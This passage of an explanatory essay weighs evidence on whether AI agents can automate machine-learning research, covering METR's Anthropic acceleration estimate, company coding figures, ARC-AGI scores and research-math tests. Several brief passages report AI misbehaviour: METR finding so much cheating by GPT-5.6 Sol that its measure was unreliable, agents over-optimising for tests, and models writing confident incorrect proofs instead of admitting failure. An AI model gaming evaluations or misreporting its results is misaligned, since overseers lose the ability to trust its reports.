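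The agents' errors of judgment are easier to establish. Of 552 abstracts reporting no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect, which is close to the mistake Nguyen criticised. Some agents also mistook technical faults for findings, and one plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Agents were much better at finding mistakes when they could look at the code. While reviews were interrupted at a journal that the agents ran, the editor agent read the code behind three submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between code and claims in each. Reviewers that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they repeated the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, partly because those versions disclosed the limitation. An agent that depends on such reviews would have trouble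 telling whether its revisions had helped.

### Whether anyone can judge novelty

Human experts are not very consistent either. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. For example, if each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers, and both accept 12 or 13 of the same papers, they disagree on about 25.

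Judgments of an idea's novelty can also change after someone carries it out. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes research in which reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, but less feasible. After experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the human projects. A count of original proposals could therefore be a misleading measure of how much original research an agent would complete.

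Reviewers' own preferences also affect their ratings. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists favoured ideas similar to their own and valued likely success above novelty. If the same holds in machine learning, which the survey did not cover, a reviewer in a shadow evaluation might undervalue an approach very different from the original. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, although a model trained on the scientists' ratings did better.

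A more specific failure is that AI judges can identify a question as open but fail to report that it is. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a language modelling conference. The papers came out after the models were trained, and Zyskind removed them from the models' search results. Each model first answered a researcher's ordinary question about whether anyone had studied the subject. In a separate session, given the same papers, the model had to answer yes or no.

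GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to choose, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. This gap was at least 30 percentage points for all six systems tested. Ordinary answers most often acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier papers as having done most of the work.

Some hedging is reasonable, because an open question may differ from published research in only one detail, but the models often exaggerated the overlap. On the 40 questions, 34 of 43 claims that a paper had nearly answered the question were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when asked to check the paper separately. The models could also recognise questions that had already been studied. On a wider set of questions, their yes-or-no judgments were 89% to 99% accurate when studied and open questions counted equally.

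How Zyskind phrased the request made a large difference. When Zyskind asked for the probability that somebody had already studied a question, a studied question received a higher value than an open one about 84% of the time. When Zyskind asked for a novelty score instead, the corresponding figure was 52%, barely better than chance. A novelty score also covers how large or important a step the work would be, not only whether someone has already done it.

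More capable models gave more accurate judgments but had larger gaps between those judgments and their ordinary answers. Across 22 models that read identical papers, a general measure of capability correlated at 0.65 with accuracy and 0.81 with the size of the gap. The gap was easy to narrow. When Zyskind built each answer from the model's own yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the papers, the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open rose from 8% to 95%.

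The agents in *Automating ML for Science* made the opposite mistake when they presented the cosine schedule as a breakthrough. They were describing their own work, whereas Zyskind's models were comparing someone else's question with a list of similar papers. A research agent has to do both, so it could make both mistakes, presenting a standard technique as a discovery and abandoning a question that nobody has answered.

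Novelty counts that rely on AI judges may contain either error. Li and colleagues had the judge choose from fixed categories, which is closer to the yes-or-no format that worked well, but they also told it to reject anything doubtful. A fairer count would mix human and agent solutions to the same tasks, hide who wrote them, and ask several experts to name any earlier work that each solution repeats.

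## Records of AI research work inside AI companies

Unlike those agents, agents inside frontier AI companies work on the developers' unpublished methods and can read private code and logs, so the companies' records should be the most direct evidence on claims 2 and 4. Little of this evidence is public, and people draw opposite conclusions from what is available. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, an account of a July 2025 workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, notes that some observers see companies' growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

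Both views are compatible with rapid progress and a lot of AI-written code. They differ on whether models can take over all of the research, including coming up with the ideas, and the published figures contain much less information about that.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has published the fullest outside examination so far of AI research inside an AI company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

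The main public measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

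The estimate depends on the choice of models and method. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

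Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Recent internal models make that harder to argue, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But outsiders cannot test those models, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to them either.

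METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress has doubled, AI has added 0.8 times the old rate and other factors have added 0.2 times. If the true speed-up is only 1.3 times, AI has added 0.24 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

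Readers cannot check that reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the evidence most likely to show whether better methods drove the acceleration and what still limits the agents. METR reports no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year, but the public has to take this largely on trust.

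An earlier case shows how much a public summary can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

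### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the people doing the research. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

The first step of the argument separates training compute from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth in capabilities. If compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double:

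0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2.

If methods previously supplied two-thirds of the growth, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra calculates a range of 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

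pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If AI increases only labour, the labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and reaches a very uncertain estimate of about 10. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about 12.

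Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute rise together, far less extra labour explains the same result:

| Increase in the pace of discovery | Labour needed if only labour rises | Labour needed if experiment compute rises by the same factor |
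|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 3 times |

Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the effects of AI on AI research, that weights labour at 0.55 and experiment compute at 0.45. If both increased equally, labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. This objection holds despite METR's finding about training compute, because experiment compute is a separate input. One could still credit AI with part of the extra experiments' effect, since they were worth buying only because AI had made the researchers faster.

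Both versions treat AI's contribution as an amount of labour, without specifying the kind. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. A researcher with that extra time could come up with every idea and use agents only to carry them out. A large uplift is therefore possible even if no AI model has ever proposed a useful method.

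It does count against the broadest form of claim 2. If frontier work as a whole were beyond the models, they could hardly have made it much faster. Sceptics could still argue that people do a small but essential part that models cannot.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" does not distinguish between ideas and execution either. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

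### Code and surveys as measures of research

Companies publish figures about code more readily than figures about discoveries. In *When AI Builds Itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

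Google has reported a similar trend. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI's share of the company's new code was 25% in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% most recently, with human developers reviewing the result. Google also said that people and agents together had completed a complex code migration six times as fast as a year before. Moving existing software to a new system is demanding work, but it needs few new ideas.

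Estimating research output from such figures requires strong assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines of code. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion. It assumes that code is as good and as concise, line for line, as it was before 2025. If models write twice as many lines for the same job, an eightfold increase in lines is only a fourfold increase in work done.

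The rest of the job also limits the gain. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a podcast discussion from September, John Schulman said that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive. Schulman is chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI. Suppose writing code takes 60% of the time on a project. A model that did all of it instantly would make the project

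1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

times as fast, and after that no further improvement in coding would help. The remaining 40% would include choosing questions and interpreting results, the steps where agents did worst in the expert reviews.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are no more reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median 3x change in their speed but only a 1.4x to 2x change in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR had expected this difference, and it gave tentative reasons to doubt even the lower numbers. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR judged the survey weak evidence because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing, and because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The staff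 reports of a twelvefold uplift deserve similar caution, even though they fit Cotra's calculation.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind's account appears to contradict METR's. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

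At the end of November, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Kavukcuoglu used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors.

A factor can be important without making progress faster. Suppose progress would have slowed to 70% of its old rate without AI, because researchers had already made the easy improvements. If AI kept the rate steady, it would be responsible for 30% of the progress, but a graph of capabilities would show no acceleration. This could explain how AI can write most of a company's code while the company's models improve at the usual pace.

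That would make the trend consistent with Kavukcuoglu's remark, but the explanations of particular gains are harder to reconcile. If Kavukcuoglu meant Argon, the company credited compute and investment in October and AI in November. If he meant later work, both explanations could be right. His remark came in an interview and included no measurement, so it is weaker evidence than the October report.

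The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic may be partly real, because the companies use different models, divide their compute differently and may have started using agents at different times. It may also be smaller than it looks. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, and its lowest plausible figure, 1.3, could be hard to distinguish from a steady trend on a noisy index. An outsider would need both companies' scores on one index, for unreleased and public models, to know how much the companies differ.

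The 88% figure helps show how agents work, but not who has the ideas. A person who steers a change might have invented the method or might only have told the agent which file to edit. The figure also gives little weight to important changes. If one change out of 1,000 made training twice as efficient, it would count for 0.1% of the total, the same as a corrected spelling mistake.

### OpenAI's tests on private research problems

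OpenAI has published results on problems taken from its own research. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), a report on the models' abilities and risks, rates all three GPT-5.6 models, including the largest, Sol, below High for AI self-improvement. High is the second-highest level on OpenAI's scale, below Critical.

One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's internal experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Sol did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of them. The test comes close to the setting that sceptics describe, because the experiments were internal and public documents are unlikely to explain what went wrong. OpenAI chose debugging as a possible early sign of growing research ability because it requires searching through a lot of information but not building anything new. Progress on it is therefore poor evidence that a model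 could invent the method an experiment was testing.

In another test, models wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware. The agent received reference materials, a correctness test and a speed measurement. Sol performed strongly. Public text about such hardware must be scarce compared with text about widely sold chips, so this is some evidence against a strong form of claim 1. With good documents and quick feedback, a model can apply familiar skills to unfamiliar equipment. However, OpenAI does not report how much its models had learned about the hardware in training, so it is unclear how unfamiliar the hardware was to them.

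The system card is more cautious about training itself. In a test called NanoGPT, an agent with a single chip tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model. Its score is

(baseline time − new time) / baseline time.

The best human solution scored 72.38%, meaning it trained the model in 27.62% of the original time, or about 3.6 times as fast. Sol improved substantially on GPT-5.5, but OpenAI warns that the task does not demonstrate an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs".

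On a shorter version of PostTrainBench, agents had five hours and one chip to improve each of three small models on each of four subjects. Sol was better than GPT-5.5 at preparing training data and finishing experiments in time. But the agents often relied on a few strategies and could not reliably develop a full training recipe for different models and goals. With more reasoning effort, they sometimes optimised too narrowly for the test, which lowered their scores. The fine-tuned agent that never tried distillation and the agents that spent their runs adjusting learning rates had a similar weakness.

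METR also tested Sol for OpenAI before the model's release, and detected so much cheating that it did not consider its usual measure of ability reliable. Based on other results and incident reports from OpenAI, METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, which agrees with Sol's weak result in InnovationEval. OpenAI has released stronger models since July, and the rating does not cover them.

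### Who supplies the ideas

METR's assessment of Anthropic found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at the company described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

That wording sets a high bar. A model would not meet it by suggesting a good method for a researcher to test and refine, or by working entirely alone on a less important part of training. The finding is consistent with claim 4 for the models of October 2026, but the signs of life count against treating the limit as permanent. Forecasters' recent estimates have also been too low. Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

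The guests in the September discussion emphasised different things that might hold models back. Patel had asked for the most likely technical reason that the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036, so their answers describe possible obstacles rather than forecasts. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, imagined models that became extremely good at everything people put into a test or training environment, but with a persistent gap between those environments and real work. This scenario is close to the sceptics' argument, but Millidge considered it unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice.

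Schulman thought models might remain limited by their weakest abilities, such as judgment and checking their own work. In that case, each new model would impress people at first and disappoint them after about a month, and this cycle could repeat more often than anyone expects. Such a limit would slow research on familiar questions as well as new ones.

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, wondered how far today's combination of Transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that a chip could run. If it is far, running a great many automated researchers in parallel might not bring the explosive progress that some people expect. This version of claim 4 does not depend on the training data, so more data about frontier work would not remove the problem. Patel had invited the three partly because their companies are open enough to let them speak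 publicly, which researchers with the most relevant records often cannot do.

Even complete records would leave some doubt about who deserves the credit. Suppose a researcher asks a model for twenty ways to stabilise training, sees that the ninth is worth trying and has agents test it at four model sizes. AI would get nearly all the credit if it were measured by merged code, but none if credit required full autonomy.

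To show that a model had found a scale-dependent method, a company would have to publish the model's original suggestion, the results of the small runs and the gain in a large run. It would also need to check whether the idea already appeared in a paper or an internal document, since GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt SDPO in InnovationEval without mentioning SDPO. A method that improves a frontier training run is worth most while competitors do not know about it, so a company has good commercial reasons not to publish any of this. Outsiders might therefore not hear of such a discovery for years.

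## Scores on unfamiliar tasks across model generations

AI companies publicize their models' test scores even though they may hide what the models discover, so the scores can be used to check Claim 4. If stronger models still struggle with work far from their training data, each generation should improve on familiar tasks but make little progress on unfamiliar ones. In 2026, however, some of the fastest gains came on tests designed to be unfamiliar. It is hard to tell how unfamiliar those tests still were by the time the models took them.

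### Accuracy on the line

Image recognition provides the cleanest measurements because researchers control the training data. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks. They tested each model on new images from the same source as its training data, then on images from a different source, such as photos from wildlife cameras in new places or satellite images from later years.

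When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually fell close to a straight line,

z(accuracy under the shift) = a + b × z(ordinary accuracy),

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For 1,060 models that learned from a standard set of small photographs and then faced a newly collected set, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. Training on more of the same data, training for longer or changing a model's size moved it along the line but not off it.

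An invented line with a = −0.7 and b = 1 shows what this means for the gap:

| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under the shift | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 24 |
| 95% | 83% | 12 |
| 99% | 95% | 4 |

Every model does worse on the unfamiliar images, as claim 1 predicts, but the gap closes as models improve, contrary to claim 4.

Taori and colleagues had already named this exception "effective robustness" in 2020. It is a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts. In this example, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy that reached 70% under the shift would have an effective robustness of 14 points, meaning that it copes with the change better than its general ability would suggest.

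The linear pattern holds for some shifts but not others. When Miller and colleagues tested tumour detection on tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The shifts were also mild compared with a new research problem, since only the pictures changed and the categories stayed the same.

Later work on language models found much the same pattern. In 2022 Anas Awadalla and colleagues tested over 350 question-answering models on 16 datasets, and in many cases ordinary accuracy alone determined accuracy on unfamiliar data. Models that answered from instructions or a few examples in the prompt were more robust than models fine-tuned on the original dataset. In image recognition, CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, also did much better on unfamiliar pictures than its ordinary accuracy would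 predict. Alex Fang and colleagues traced this mainly to its more diverse training data rather than to a better ability to handle unfamiliar pictures.

The same confusion affects tests of frontier models, whose training data is mostly secret. Outsiders can at best compare scores on successive versions of a test.

### Puzzles built to resist memorisation

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving it takes only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Official scores come from private puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in a puzzle. People need about five minutes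 per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in the May 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

Models that score higher on ARC-AGI-1 generally score higher on ARC-AGI-2, but the relationship is weaker than in image recognition. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and xAI's Grok 4.6, both from August 2026, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Qwen scored 42.4% and Grok 67.1%. We can't tell from these scores whether Grok generalises better or xAI trained it on more puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2.

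### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). It isn't given the rules or the goal. It has to find out what the keys do, infer what counts as winning and apply what it learns to later levels, which combine ideas from earlier ones.

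The score depends on how many moves the model makes. For each level it completes, it earns

(human moves / model's moves)²,

up to a cap, where the human figure is roughly the median among the testers who finished that level. A model that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The result is therefore not the share of games won, and 100% is a higher bar than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

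At the launch in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The rise after that was steep even in the standard setup, which gives every company's model the same simple harness:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% |
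| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 70.3% |

The 79% figure comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). No single line would fit these five models' scores. Opus 5 scored slightly lower than Sol on ARC-AGI-2 but about four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. In four months, the best score rose by about three points on ARC-AGI-2, where little room was left, and by about 49 points on ARC-AGI-3.

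### What the two setups measure

GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 70.3% in the standard harness to 100% when ARC Prize ran it in another, the Provider Adapter. The harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier reasoning they keep. The standard one discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The adapter preserves the reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long, as OpenAI's own products do. Neither harness gives the model hints about the games.

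OpenAI had complained about this in July. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol worked out each game from scratch at every move when it didn't have its earlier reasoning. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, so a headline from the news site The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is right about the difference between those two scores. But most of the progress since July must have come from the model, because Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of memory, and on the easier public games.

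The adapter is closer to a research agent's usual harness, but a model that masters short games in it can still forget instructions over a six-day project, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did.

The setup also affects which model ranks first. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, but Astra leads on ARC Prize's results page, 100% to 97.7%. That page does not list the harness used for each score, so comparing its latest ARC-AGI-3 figures with those from July would mix the two setups.

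Even so, how the models won matters for claim 1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people even once they could win. In the standard setup, Astra wrote compact notes on each game in a shorthand it invented on the spot, recording where objects were and what each control did. A model that can do this is learning rules during the test, regardless of what it learned in training.

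### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of more ordinary work, made up of real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An AI agent's score is the share of projects where its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

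That is a large gain in 13 months, but the models remain much further from human performance here than on games nobody had seen before. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly found that none of six models given tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Freelance design and office work are not far from the training data, so unfamiliarity cannot be the main reason these tasks are hard. A lack of quick, clear feedback is a likelier reason. A win in a game is clear at once, while a client's project has many requirements that only a person can judge. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, predicted this pattern in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), saying that Astra would be strongest where a program can verify the answer and would have many problems with open-ended real tasks. Large training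 runs also give feedback slowly.

### Three kinds of scale

Sceptics and optimists both talk about what "scale" will achieve, but the word can mean more pretraining compute, more reinforcement learning or longer thinking before an answer. The ARC scores suggest that these have had very different effects on performance on unfamiliar tasks.

Pretraining alone did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), pointed out that they had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, despite an enormous increase in pretraining. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the latest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without reasoning before they answered. Claim 4 fits the results on this test rather well for the kind of scaling that people mostly meant before late 2024.

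Scores jumped with models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. A run with 172 times as much compute scored 87.5%, removing about half of the remaining errors. But OpenAI had also trained this version on the test's public training puzzles, and it is unclear from these scores how much of the rise from 5% came from that training.

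GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show when longer thinking helps:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a lot in the standard setup, probably because the model there had to rebuild its understanding of the game at every move. Oddly, the model scored much higher in the standard setup with no reasoning than with low reasoning (bottom row). With its private reasoning switched off, it may have done plenty of thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

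Longer thinking therefore explains little of Astra's lead over Sol when both models can retain their reasoning. The lead must come mostly from training, but the scores do not show how much is due to pretraining and how much to reinforcement learning.

Moderate scores on the older puzzles don't require huge pretraining runs. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining on text that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It can only solve such puzzles, which is a reason not to treat a high ARC score as proof of general research ability.

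### Better generalisation or a wider distribution

Scores may be rising because models generalise further from what they learned, or because developers train on similar tasks once a test is public, which expands the training distribution to include the test. Both are probably happening, and the dispute is about how much each contributes.

A developer can easily have a model invent new ARC puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train on the reasoning behind the correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this could produce millions of examples, enough to make the official puzzles familiar to a model even if none of them had leaked.

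There is direct evidence that some of this material reached a frontier model. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained the numbers but did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. They could not tell whether Google had included the data on purpose, or how much it had raised the score.

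Private test sets rule out memorised answers, but a high score on one doesn't necessarily show that a system can handle a new kind of task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's competition winner scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for last year's winner, and that the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. The competitors had never seen those tasks, but they had built their systems for this kind of task. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, practice on similar puzzles is enough to score well.

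*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which ran an open model without internet access and scored 75.56 on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The agent did no training on the test games. It learned each game's rules as it played, by trying short sequences of moves and recording confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. But one of the chosen entries also used weights from reinforcement learning, so earlier practice at exploring games may have helped.

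The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make the second explanation less likely. It published only 25 games and gave the private ones harder and mostly different mechanics. It also compared games with one another, and considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Astra's near-perfect score on 55 such private games is the best evidence in these tests that a model can go well beyond the examples its developer could see. It is not proof, because a developer could invent its own mechanics and generate thousands of games to train on, and ARC Prize cannot inspect the training data.

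A test that is newer than the model avoids this problem, which is also why withheld-method tests use recent papers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. This is only mild evidence, because people had already written a great deal about the original game.

The low launch scores on the ARC tests are weaker evidence for the sceptics than they look. At launch, o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. These scores are partly a product of the design, because the foundation sets out to make tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. The test setup can also make scores understate ability. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a harness they had developed on a few other public games. But on another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

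If scores have risen mostly because models generalise further, research agents may also improve on problems that no developer prepared them for. If scores have risen mostly because developers widened the training distribution, agents will improve wherever developers can produce practice tasks cheaply, which excludes work that requires large training runs.

Comparing gains on old and new tests would help to separate general improvement from practice. If a new model beats its predecessor by 40 points on a public test, a 35-point lead on a fresh test that people find equally hard would mean that most of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar tasks, while a 5-point lead would mean that most of it came from practice. ARC Prize could try this by commissioning new games and running both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on them before any developer had seen them. It would have to keep the games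 that Astra does well on, because selecting only games that current models fail would guarantee a low score.

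## New results in mathematics, and whether machine-learning research will follow

Nobody can train a model on the solution to an unsolved problem. Open problems in mathematics therefore avoid a doubt that affects games and puzzles, where a developer might have guessed the mechanics and had its model practise on them. A correct solution is new unless someone had already published it unnoticed. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on a public list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős went from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier.

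### From First Proof to the Riemann hypothesis

In early 2026, models still looked weak at research mathematics. Mohammed Abouzaid and other mathematicians had created First Proof, a test of ten questions from their own work whose answers had never been public. The strongest public systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, failed nearly all of them. According to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026), the systems wrote long, confident, incorrect proofs instead of reporting that they could not solve the problems.

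The errors look a lot like what claim 1 predicts. In two cases, models replaced something unfamiliar with something familiar without mentioning it. One question, from Martin Hairer, concerned probability measures used in physics. A model assumed that two such measures were equivalent, called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned correctly from there to the wrong answer. The assumption fails in three dimensions, the case Hairer had asked about. On another question, some attempts replaced the problem's unusual polynomials with their ordinary counterparts and so solved a different, known problem.

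Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also generated eight proofs with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. All eight depended on a claim the model had not justified, but none contained a confirmed invented citation, so checking the citations would not have caught the errors.

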